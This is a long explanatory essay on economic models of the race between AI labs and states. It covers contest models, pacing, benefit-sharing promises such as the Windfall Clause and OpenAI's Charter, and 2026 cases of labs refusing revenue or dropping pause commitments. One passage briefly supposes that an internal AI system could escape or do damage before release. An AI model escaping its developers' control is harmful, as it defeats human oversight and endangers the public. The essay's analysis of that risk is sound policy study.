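Gan presents these numbers as an illustration. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The contest must therefore contribute the 7.5 points to explain such a fast race, but nobody has measured its contribution. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

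Many AI researchers estimate that the danger is even lower, with survey medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's calibration no longer works below about 12%, because the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability even if speed didn't help them win the prize.

### One lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab slows down and the other two respond as best they can. The formulas give the slower lab's chance of winning the prize as well:

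| Slower lab's spending on capability | Each rival's spending | Slower lab's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | The same if all three slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same restraint would achieve if every lab adopted it, and the lab's rivals benefit most. If the lab slows to 0.06%, its own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If it slows to 10%, its payoff is nearly unchanged and each rival's rises by about 40%. A modest slowdown may therefore do a lab little harm, though it improves its rivals' position.

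A voluntary agreement to slow down would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 deals with safety controls and sets no limit on speed.

When one lab slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But with three or more labs, an extra month's lead also improves a lab's chances by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. Gan shows that with N labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's own business. With two labs, the rival always slows a little. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's business, and with five, more than 15 times.

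The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2026 model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Rivals have to believe this commitment, just as they would have to believe a commitment to low margins.

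### More competitors, and races nobody wants

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also found that with more firms, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The labs in Gan's model behave similarly. With two labs, they would spend 11% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53%. With four, they would spend all they could, and the chance would rise to 81%.

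Firms may race even when each expects a loss, because staying out can mean a larger one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company $100 billion. Its rival is already racing, which creates a 20% chance of catastrophe, and joining would raise the chance to 25%. If the company stays out, it expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins, its expected loss from catastrophe rises to $25 billion, but it also gets a chance at a prize, worth $15 billion on average, which reduces its expected loss to $10 billion. It therefore races, although both companies might prefer that neither did. UChicago News suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about.

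In this example, a catastrophe that cost more than $300 billion would deter the company from racing. Joining the race adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and at that cost the added expected loss would outweigh the $15 billion gain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter racing, because in Tan's model each company faces the same danger whether it or its rival deploys first. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 25% either way, the company would be $15 billion better off racing, whatever a catastrophe cost.

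The disagreement is therefore about whether one company's caution changes the total danger. It probably does if the company is ahead and its rivals need time to catch up, but it may change very little if several others are about to release the same thing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once they think the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes countries deciding whether to start a race. Once a race is under way, each side already expects the other to keep accelerating.

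### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that labs would slow down without any rule if each published its capability research immediately. They would then all work from the same knowledge and reach every milestone together, so speed would not help any lab win the prize.

Publishing also gives each lab a reason to care about the whole danger. A lab that keeps its research private gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. With open publication, one lab's research moves all three forward, but by only a third as much. Its effects on the arrival date and on the total danger shrink in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs them as it would under a common rule, and the hurdle falls to 0.25%. If the labs kept their research private but a lottery awarded the prize, the hurdle would still be 0.75%.

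Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which in Gan's calibration raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 44%. DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters of finished models, but rivals cannot see its research for the next one. Labs could also keep their best ideas private, and published findings would help foreign competitors that had not agreed to publish theirs. Gan counts only the danger of losing control of AI, but open publication could also help people use AI to cause harm, so its overall effect on safety could be worse than the model suggests.

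### When two companies can pace each other

Gan's labs each choose one speed and keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research and public institutions improve at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what that research and those institutions can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen that would end both companies' profits.

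Suppose a year of full-speed work adds 20% to a company's own profit and takes 10% off its rival's. Safety improves half as fast as the companies could advance, so keeping pace with it costs a company half a year's progress every year. A company that slows down alone gives up 10% a year in profit growth. If both slow down, each gives up the same 10% but avoids a 5% loss from its rival's progress, so the net cost is only 5%. Assuming that the danger is constant once AI has outrun safety, there are three possibilities:

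| Yearly chance of disaster beyond the safe level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both companies race, and neither would want an agreement to slow down |
| Between 5% and 10% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria, though both companies prefer pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safe level. If the leader waits and its rival slows down after catching up, both can continue safely. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and it ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A leader that expects this will therefore race.

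Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind always races until it catches up, because the danger depends only on the more advanced company. The leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further. Once they are level, both pause until safety has caught up and then advance together. If safety is so far behind that waiting would take too long, they keep racing.

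Pacing therefore lets the leader make the race safer, but the leader gives up its lead. A follower has even less to gain by slowing down. In this model, its caution does not reduce the danger, and slowing down makes the leader less willing to wait, because the leader would have to wait longer.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If safety improved at three quarters of the companies' full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, because the companies would give up less by keeping pace with safety.

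### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs often use a new model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a company's progress only a year later, the company can break an agreement for a year before they respond. In the example, where pacing means half speed, it would by then be ahead by half a year of full-speed work. Its rivals could start racing too, but that would not eliminate its lead.

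In the middle range, pacing therefore holds only if rivals can see each other's progress soon enough. With the same numbers, and owners who discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing could hold with a delay of up to about a year if the danger was 5.5% a year, and up to about six years if it was 7.5%. When the danger is above the upper limit, pacing can hold however long the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. Emery and colleagues found that close rivals cut corners when they learn how close they are, but in their model each team chooses its safety level only once. If companies can keep responding to each other, seeing a rival's progress also lets a company check that the rival is still holding back.

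The model assumes that a system is harmless until its developer releases it. If an internal system could escape or do damage, hidden progress would be more dangerous than the model implies.

### Letting a rival go first

Some failures would be serious but not catastrophic, and other companies could learn from them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when a company would prefer to wait and see what happens to its rival's product. In their model, each of two companies can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. An unsafe system causes harm as soon as it is released, and its owner pays part of the cost and withdraws it.

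Suppose the market is worth $100 million in each of two periods, and both companies' systems have the same 30% chance of being unsafe. They are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A company that has the market to itself would owe $400 million for an unsafe system, and two companies that share the market would owe $200 million each. If both release now, each can expect

0.7 × (50 + 50) − 0.3 × 200 = $10 million

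If one company waits while its rival releases, it learns whether its own system is safe without having to release it. Its earnings then depend on how many customers the rival keeps. If the rival keeps 60%, the company that waited can expect 0.7 × $40 million, or $28 million, so waiting is clearly better. If the rival keeps 90%, waiting brings only $7 million, and the company should release now as well.

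In the second case, both companies might do better by holding back. If testing could detect every unsafe system, each could expect $35 million by testing first and releasing later. Neither would want to release early if it was sure the other would wait. But if each expects the other to release early, both will. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on safety, driven by "fear of missing out". A strong first-mover advantage makes it more likely.

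Companies can also release too late. If tests are unreliable, each company may wait for the other to go first, although the two would earn more in total if both released now and found out whether their systems were safe.

A company can gain by being second when customers switch easily and a failure does limited damage. Waiting to learn from a rival doesn't help if the rival's failure would destroy both companies.

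### Racing in the laboratory

These models assume that companies calculate well and care mainly about profit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave. Their analysis covers 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

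Unsafe development also paid more in every round:

| Own choice | Payoff if the other is safe | Payoff if the other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who got further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Over nine rounds, two people who always played safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 90%, two who always played unsafe would average less than 7.

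Domingos and Han expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the other player's last move. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 80% higher if the other had just chosen unsafe.

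The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe, each step of a player's lead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and no longer significant when the analysis left out people's first moves. Being ahead did not seem to make players more careful if they had just chosen unsafe. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

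The setback in this game hit only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a reckless rival than of whether a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the game in a follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini models. Among the human players, winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers.

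Falling behind affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to gamble, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

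It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices changed when the researchers did some of the arithmetic for it. So these results are a poor guide to how AI companies would behave, or even how the same models would behave in a real race.

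### When a slower company keeps its lead

A company that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. In Gan's contest, a lab with a 12-month lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If it spends six of those months on safety while the others carry on, its chance falls to 44%. If it spends all 12, its chance is 33%, the same as each rival's.

Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. If the prize is worth three times each lab's own business, spending six months of the lead on safety lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 14%, including the cost of waiting. To make up for that, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe has to rise by about a sixth. If that chance starts at 25%, six months of safety work would need to raise it to 29%, which seems possible. If it starts at 90%, even perfect safety would not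 be enough, so a leader who cared only about the company's profit would keep racing, although a 10% chance of catastrophe is terrible for everyone else. A leader who also cared about the public would slow down at a lower level of danger.

A company that is level with its rivals has no lead to give up, so slowing down alone mostly improves their chances, unless they can see what it is doing and have good reason to slow down too. They are more likely to do so if the danger is high, there are few competitors and being first brings only a modest advantage. Promises to share the winner's gains could reduce that advantage.

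A company that is already behind is least able to make the race safer by slowing down, and its efforts to catch up limit how long the leader can slow down and stay ahead. Liang hopes to bring DeepSeek within three to six months of the American labs. If he succeeds, a leading American lab could spend at most that long on extra safety work before DeepSeek caught up.

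## Promising to share the winner's gains

A trailing company has less reason to hurry if it will do reasonably well even when the leader wins. The leader can arrange this by promising, before the race ends, to share its gains if it wins. The promise limits the leader's profits only after it wins, so the leader pays nothing while it is still racing.

In the raffle, two equal firms competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25 and have an expected payoff of 25. Suppose firm 1 promises to pay firm 2 20 if firm 1 wins. Firm 1 then gets 80 for winning and nothing for losing, while firm 2 gets 100 for winning and 20 for losing, so both gain 80 by winning rather than losing. Each spends 20, and the odds stay even. Firm 1's expected payoff falls to 20, and firm 2's rises to 40.

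Firm 1 gives up some of its own payoff for a less intense race that mostly benefits its rival. This could still be worthwhile if the race is dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out both companies' payoffs, and neither company considers how its own effort affects the danger. The promise then leaves firm 1 better off only if it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than a quarter, for example from 60% to over 75%. If that chance is already above 80%, it can't rise by that much.

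The result changes if the 20 goes to the public. A rival that cares only about its own money gets nothing for losing, so it still plays for 100, and firm 1's chance of winning falls to about 44%. The table compares these promises, along with two in which both companies take part:

| Promise | Stakes of firms 1 and 2 | Efforts | Firm 1's chance | Payoffs after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 25 and 25 |
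| Firm 1 promises 20 to firm 2 | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 50% | 20 and 40 |
| Firm 1 promises 20 to the public | 80 and 100 | 19.8 and 24.7 | 44% | 15.8 and 30.9 |
| Each promises 20 to the other | 60 and 60 | 15 and 15 | 50% | 35 and 35 |
| Each promises 20 to the public | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 50% | 20 and 20 |

A company that promises to share its gains with its rival makes the race less intense, but promising to share them with the public mainly puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same. Companies do best when they promise to share with each other, even if there is no danger. But firm 1 earns 5 more by promising nothing, whatever firm 2 does, so they would need a contract that binds both at once.

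Companies may also consider how their own choices affect the danger. A blog post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, derives a rule for this case. Suppose that moving staff from safety work to capability work would make a company 10% more likely to win, but its system 5% less likely to be safe. The move benefits the company only if a rival's victory is worth less than half as much to it as its own. If the rival's victory is worth 30% as much, the company will cut safety, but it won't if a promise to share the gains raises that to 60%.

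### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal of this kind is a promise to the public. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The donation depends on a company's yearly profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy:

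| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Donation |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $125 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $125 billion of yearly profit and very little until it made $1.25 trillion. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion owes $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. In the raffle, giving up 10% would reduce a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%.

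Signing the clause has a low expected cost while success is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a company with a 1% chance, as of 2019, of reaching such profits by 2060 would face an expected cost of $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Their stated discount rate of 10% gives closer to $1 billion.) But if a company had a 20% chance of getting there in ten years, the same calculation would give about $375 billion, so the companies most likely to win have the most reason to refuse.

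American law would probably allow directors to agree to the clause. Courts generally defer to directors who think a donation will benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the directors could have known at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when he received them.

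Enforcement is harder, because a signatory could exploit loopholes in the contract or use accounting tricks to make its profits look smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting would solve only part of this problem. They also worry that companies that don't sign could outcompete those that do. No frontier lab appears to have signed.

A tax would avoid the handicap because it would apply to every company in the country, as in the last row of the raffle table. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall. However, a tax needs a political majority and one country's tax would not bind foreign rivals, whereas the clause needs only willing companies. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way because taxes may not be enough if the major AI labs monopolise windfall profits.

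### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 Charter, which was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This gives a leader a reason to be careful, since OpenAI might then stop competing and help it. But the Charter doesn't entitle OpenAI to anything in return, so OpenAI could give up a lot by keeping the promise. Suppose OpenAI has a 25% chance of winning a prize of 100, and the leader has a 75% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if OpenAI keeps racing and 10% if it stops and helps. Ignoring the effort involved, racing is worth 0.7 × 25, or 17.5, to OpenAI. It would need a share of about 19.4 to do as well by stopping.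 If the leader promised it 20 and OpenAI promised to stop and help, both would gain. OpenAI's expected payoff would rise from 17.5 to 18, and the leader's from 52.5 to 72.

Probably no one could force OpenAI to keep its promise. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and the Charter gives rivals no way to challenge that judgement.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave state regulators some influence. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If stopping counts as a safety decision, the directors could not cite lost profit as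 a reason to keep racing.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is weaker on this point. It requires the company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but edits to the Charter aren't on the list of changes that require notice. The people who would have to act on the promise also have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

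The promise's current status is unclear. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition critical of the restructuring, listed it among the commitments that had survived, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but it also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, a view that may make OpenAI reluctant to leave the race to a single rival.

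### Why a small share might be enough

In a 2018 talk on what he called "Paretotopian" goals, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave a more general reason for sharing. He argued that if AI makes the world vastly richer, even a small share will be worth far more than anyone has today, so people who fight for the rest would gain little and could lose everything.

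The argument depends on extra wealth mattering less to those who already have a lot. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth is equally valuable. Two sides start with 1 unit of wealth each, and AI will raise their combined wealth from 2 to 2,000. An equal split gives each side 1,000, or three tenfold increases. A side that takes 90% gets 1,800, which is worth only 3.26 tenfold increases. The other side is still 200 times as rich as it was at the start.

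Suppose a catastrophe would leave both sides no better off than they are today. A side that was sure of getting 90% would still prefer an equal split if taking the larger share added more than 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it valued every dollar equally, it would accept up to 44 points of added risk to get the larger share.

Companies are closer to the second case. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies gains about as much from the last billion dollars one of them earns as from the first. Drexler's argument therefore fits individuals and perhaps countries better than companies. It is also a general argument for making agreements, and it doesn't include a specific text to sign or a condition that would trigger one.

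### Sharing between states

Countries could promise to share AI's benefits with rivals, for example as money, access to AI models or computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that distributing windfall profits internationally could make competition between countries less hostile. Two models support the idea that the gap between winning and losing matters, but they apply to governments rather than companies.

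*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology as it is or wait until it understands it better. Winning is worth 0, a shared disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the states, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A simplified example shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose deploying now gives it a 40% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a 30% chance of losing to its rival. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing to the rival −e, its expected payoff from deploying is −0.3 − 0.3e, compared with −e if it waits and lets the rival win. It therefore gambles if e is above about 0.43. If benefit sharing reduced e from 0.6 to 0.3, the state would wait.

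In the full model, lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely. But it makes some safety improvements backfire, because states are more tempted to use a safer technology. In one low-enmity example, the state that is behind can hold back when its most powerful option has an 18% chance of causing a disaster, but both states use theirs once the chance falls below 17%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the paper, a state that races wins more often. In one setting, it wins 82% of the time against an equally capable state that pauses. But a racing state's victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a state that pauses can still win safely later.

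Let w be what the winner gets, l what the loser gets and C the cost of a catastrophe, all measured against a total prize of 1. For equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that a mutual pause is an equilibrium if

C ≥ 2.59(w − l) − w

A state will pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ 9.86(w − l) − w

The gap between winning and losing, w − l, has a large effect in both conditions. The table shows what happens if each state promises the other part of the prize:

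| Loser's share | Cost of catastrophe needed for a mutual pause | Cost needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.4 |

A catastrophe that does as much damage as the whole prize is worth would be enough to sustain a pause if the loser gets 20% of the prize, but not if the loser gets nothing. When the damage lies between the two figures in a table row, racing is also an equilibrium, so the states have to trust each other to pause.

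A state that is far behind needs a stronger reason to pause. If its rival would win 95% of the time after a mutual pause, the weaker state keeps racing unless the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times the value of the prize. Promising the loser 20% of the prize lowers this threshold to 2.2 times.

No treaty in force shares the gains from AI in this way, but the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea promises to share gains from another technology. Article 82 requires a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore to pay part of the proceeds to an international body. Payments start in a site's sixth year of production at 1% of the value of production and rise to 7% by the twelfth year. Countries agreed on this clear trigger and rate before such production was practical. But few if any payments have come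 due, and the United States never joined the convention.

### Will the winner keep its promise?

A company that promises to share its gains would have to keep that promise when it is richest, and perhaps more powerful than the courts that would enforce it. The company can also change the terms before it wins. OpenAI dropped its profit cap before any investor had reached it. Its contract with Microsoft once included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, reported that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

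Doubts about a promise hurt honest companies. Suppose firm 2 thinks firm 1 has an even chance of breaking its promise to pay 20. If firm 1 means to pay, it now wins only 47% of the time, because firm 2 competes harder than it would if it trusted the promise. If firm 1 means to cheat, it wins almost 53% of the time, because firm 2 still relaxes a little.

A company could make its promise more believable by paying early. If two labs each gave the other 20% of their shares today, the winner would not have to decide later whether to pay. The labs would still need courts to protect shareholders' rights, but courts already do that for ordinary companies.

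Competition law could stop them, though. Two rivals that own large parts of each other have less reason to compete on price or quality, which antitrust authorities try to prevent. Even agreements about safety raise this problem. In September 2026, Altman hinted at a pact between the leading labs to address safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Dario Amodei wrote the next day that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A contract to divide the winner's profits would probably need that support even more.

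### When power is the prize

Sharing money reduces competitors' effort less if they mainly want control. Suppose winning brings each firm 100 in profit and is worth another 100 because the winner decides how the technology develops. If firm 1 promises its rival 20 of the profit, the difference between winning and losing falls from 200 to 180 for both firms. Total effort then falls by 10%, compared with 20% if they cared only about profit. If control were worth 900, effort would fall by only 2%.

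Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", as Euronews reported. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That could lower the stakes for both companies, because the loser could use the technology too. But access to a model doesn't give anyone a say in how its owner trains the next one, and the owner can usually withdraw access.

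To reduce the stake in control, the winner would have to share decisions as well as money. For example, it could give its rivals seats on its board or a veto over the most dangerous projects. These rights are harder to divide than profits because only one company can have the final word. They would also have to take effect before the race ends, because a winner that no longer needs anyone's cooperation could ignore a veto.

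## AI companies that refused revenue or slowed down

Turning down a contract or stopping a training run costs a company money immediately. That makes it better evidence of what the company will give up than a promise about how to use a future victory, which costs nothing until somebody wins. Frontier labs turned down contracts and stopped training runs several times in 2026, and their rivals had to decide whether to follow.

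### What a refusal can prove

Customers can't directly check how careful an AI company is, so they look for signals, which are actions that reveal it. Refusing revenue works as a signal only if a less scrupulous company would lose too much by copying it.

Suppose a contract would bring in a profit of $60 million but would let the buyer use the product in harmful ways. A careful company counts that harm, and the staff who might quit over it, as a cost of $40 million. Refusing therefore costs the careful company $20 million and a careless one the full $60 million. What each does depends on how much extra business it would win by seeming careful:

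| Extra business from seeming careful | Careful company | Careless company | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | accepts | accepts | nothing |
| $40 million | refuses | accepts | which company is careful |
| $80 million | refuses | refuses | nothing |

A refusal also proves little if the company had little to lose by it, for example because it would never have won the contract.

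### The Defense Department dispute

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was to the US Defense Department. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026, it demanded the right to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The department replied that the law already covered such uses and that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions.

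Anthropic refused to give in before the department's 27 February deadline. About an hour before it expired, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. This could force defence contractors to drop Claude from their military work.

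Losing the $200 million contract alone would have been a small sacrifice, about 2% of a year's revenue. *Two Anthropics*, an essay critical of the company, puts its annual revenue at roughly $10 billion by then. But Hegseth had threatened to apply the label before the deadline, so Anthropic knew that refusing might cost it much more. It later told a court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it would probably have chosen a less expensive way.

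OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it ruled out the same two uses, but the agreement allowed any lawful purpose and relied on existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards to prevent them. After users and staff protested, OpenAI added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms OpenAI got, but OpenAI also took the business.

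The public reacted strongly. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Such jumps can still involve few users. If one user in 1,000 deletes an app on a normal day, and that rate quadruples for a day, the company loses three more users in every 1,000.

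A lasting effect is harder to find. Anthropic's slight lead over OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's July data could be one, but its share was already rising before the dispute, partly because Claude Code was popular with programmers.

The courts gave Anthropic only partial relief. In March, a federal judge in California suspended the ban and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. In April, an appeals court in Washington left a second version of the label in force while it considered the case. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that in May the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, not including Anthropic, to use their products on its classified networks.

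### Advertising in chatbots

Anthropic gave up less by refusing advertising. In February 2026, as OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude, arguing that a chatbot funded by advertisers has a reason to steer conversations toward their products. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing this policy and said it would explain why if it did.

The cost of refusing ads depends on how many people use a chatbot for free. If ads brought in $5 a year per free user, a company with 800 million free users would give up $4 billion a year, while one with 20 million would give up $100 million. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users than OpenAI. A careless company in its position could also have promised not to run ads at little cost, so the promise is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic is.

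The Super Bowl commercials that mocked OpenAI's ads also brought Claude more users. The bank BNP Paribas estimated that its daily users rose by 11% after the game. Other companies also held back from advertising, though not necessarily because of Anthropic. Google said it had no plans to put ads in its Gemini app that year, but it could afford to wait because it earns so much from search ads. Perplexity, which runs a search chatbot and had tried ads early, began phasing them out because it feared users would stop trusting the chatbot's answers.

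OpenAI carried on with its ads. If they drove users away, the loss wasn't large enough to change its plans.

### Safety policies and their escape clauses

The clearest case of rivals copying a restraint began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards that had to be ready before a model reached each level. Anthropic would pause if they weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. California has required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026.

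The companies also copied one another's exceptions to their safety commitments. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's policy says that its safeguards are worth much less to society if other companies don't adopt them, and Anthropic's policy had a similar clause.

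An escape clause makes a strict policy easier to adopt. It may also discourage cheating, because a company that relaxes its own policy frees its rivals to do the same. But the clause makes every policy depend on the least reliable company. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to their policies for a year, there is a 41% chance that at least one won't, and the others could then invoke their clauses.

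Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to be bound by a unilateral promise while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that one company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards without government help, and that the science of testing models has turned out less clear-cut than it had hoped.

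*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* partly supports this reasoning. In its calibrated model of the race, a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger far less than a rule that applied to every lab would. But the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on rivals. Anthropic made it knowing that it had competitors, and withdrew it before it had to pause.

Anthropic still says that it would delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition makes sense because a leader is in the best position to slow down. But it is hard to enforce, since Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in 2026 by some measures and behind by others.

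### OpenAI's pauses

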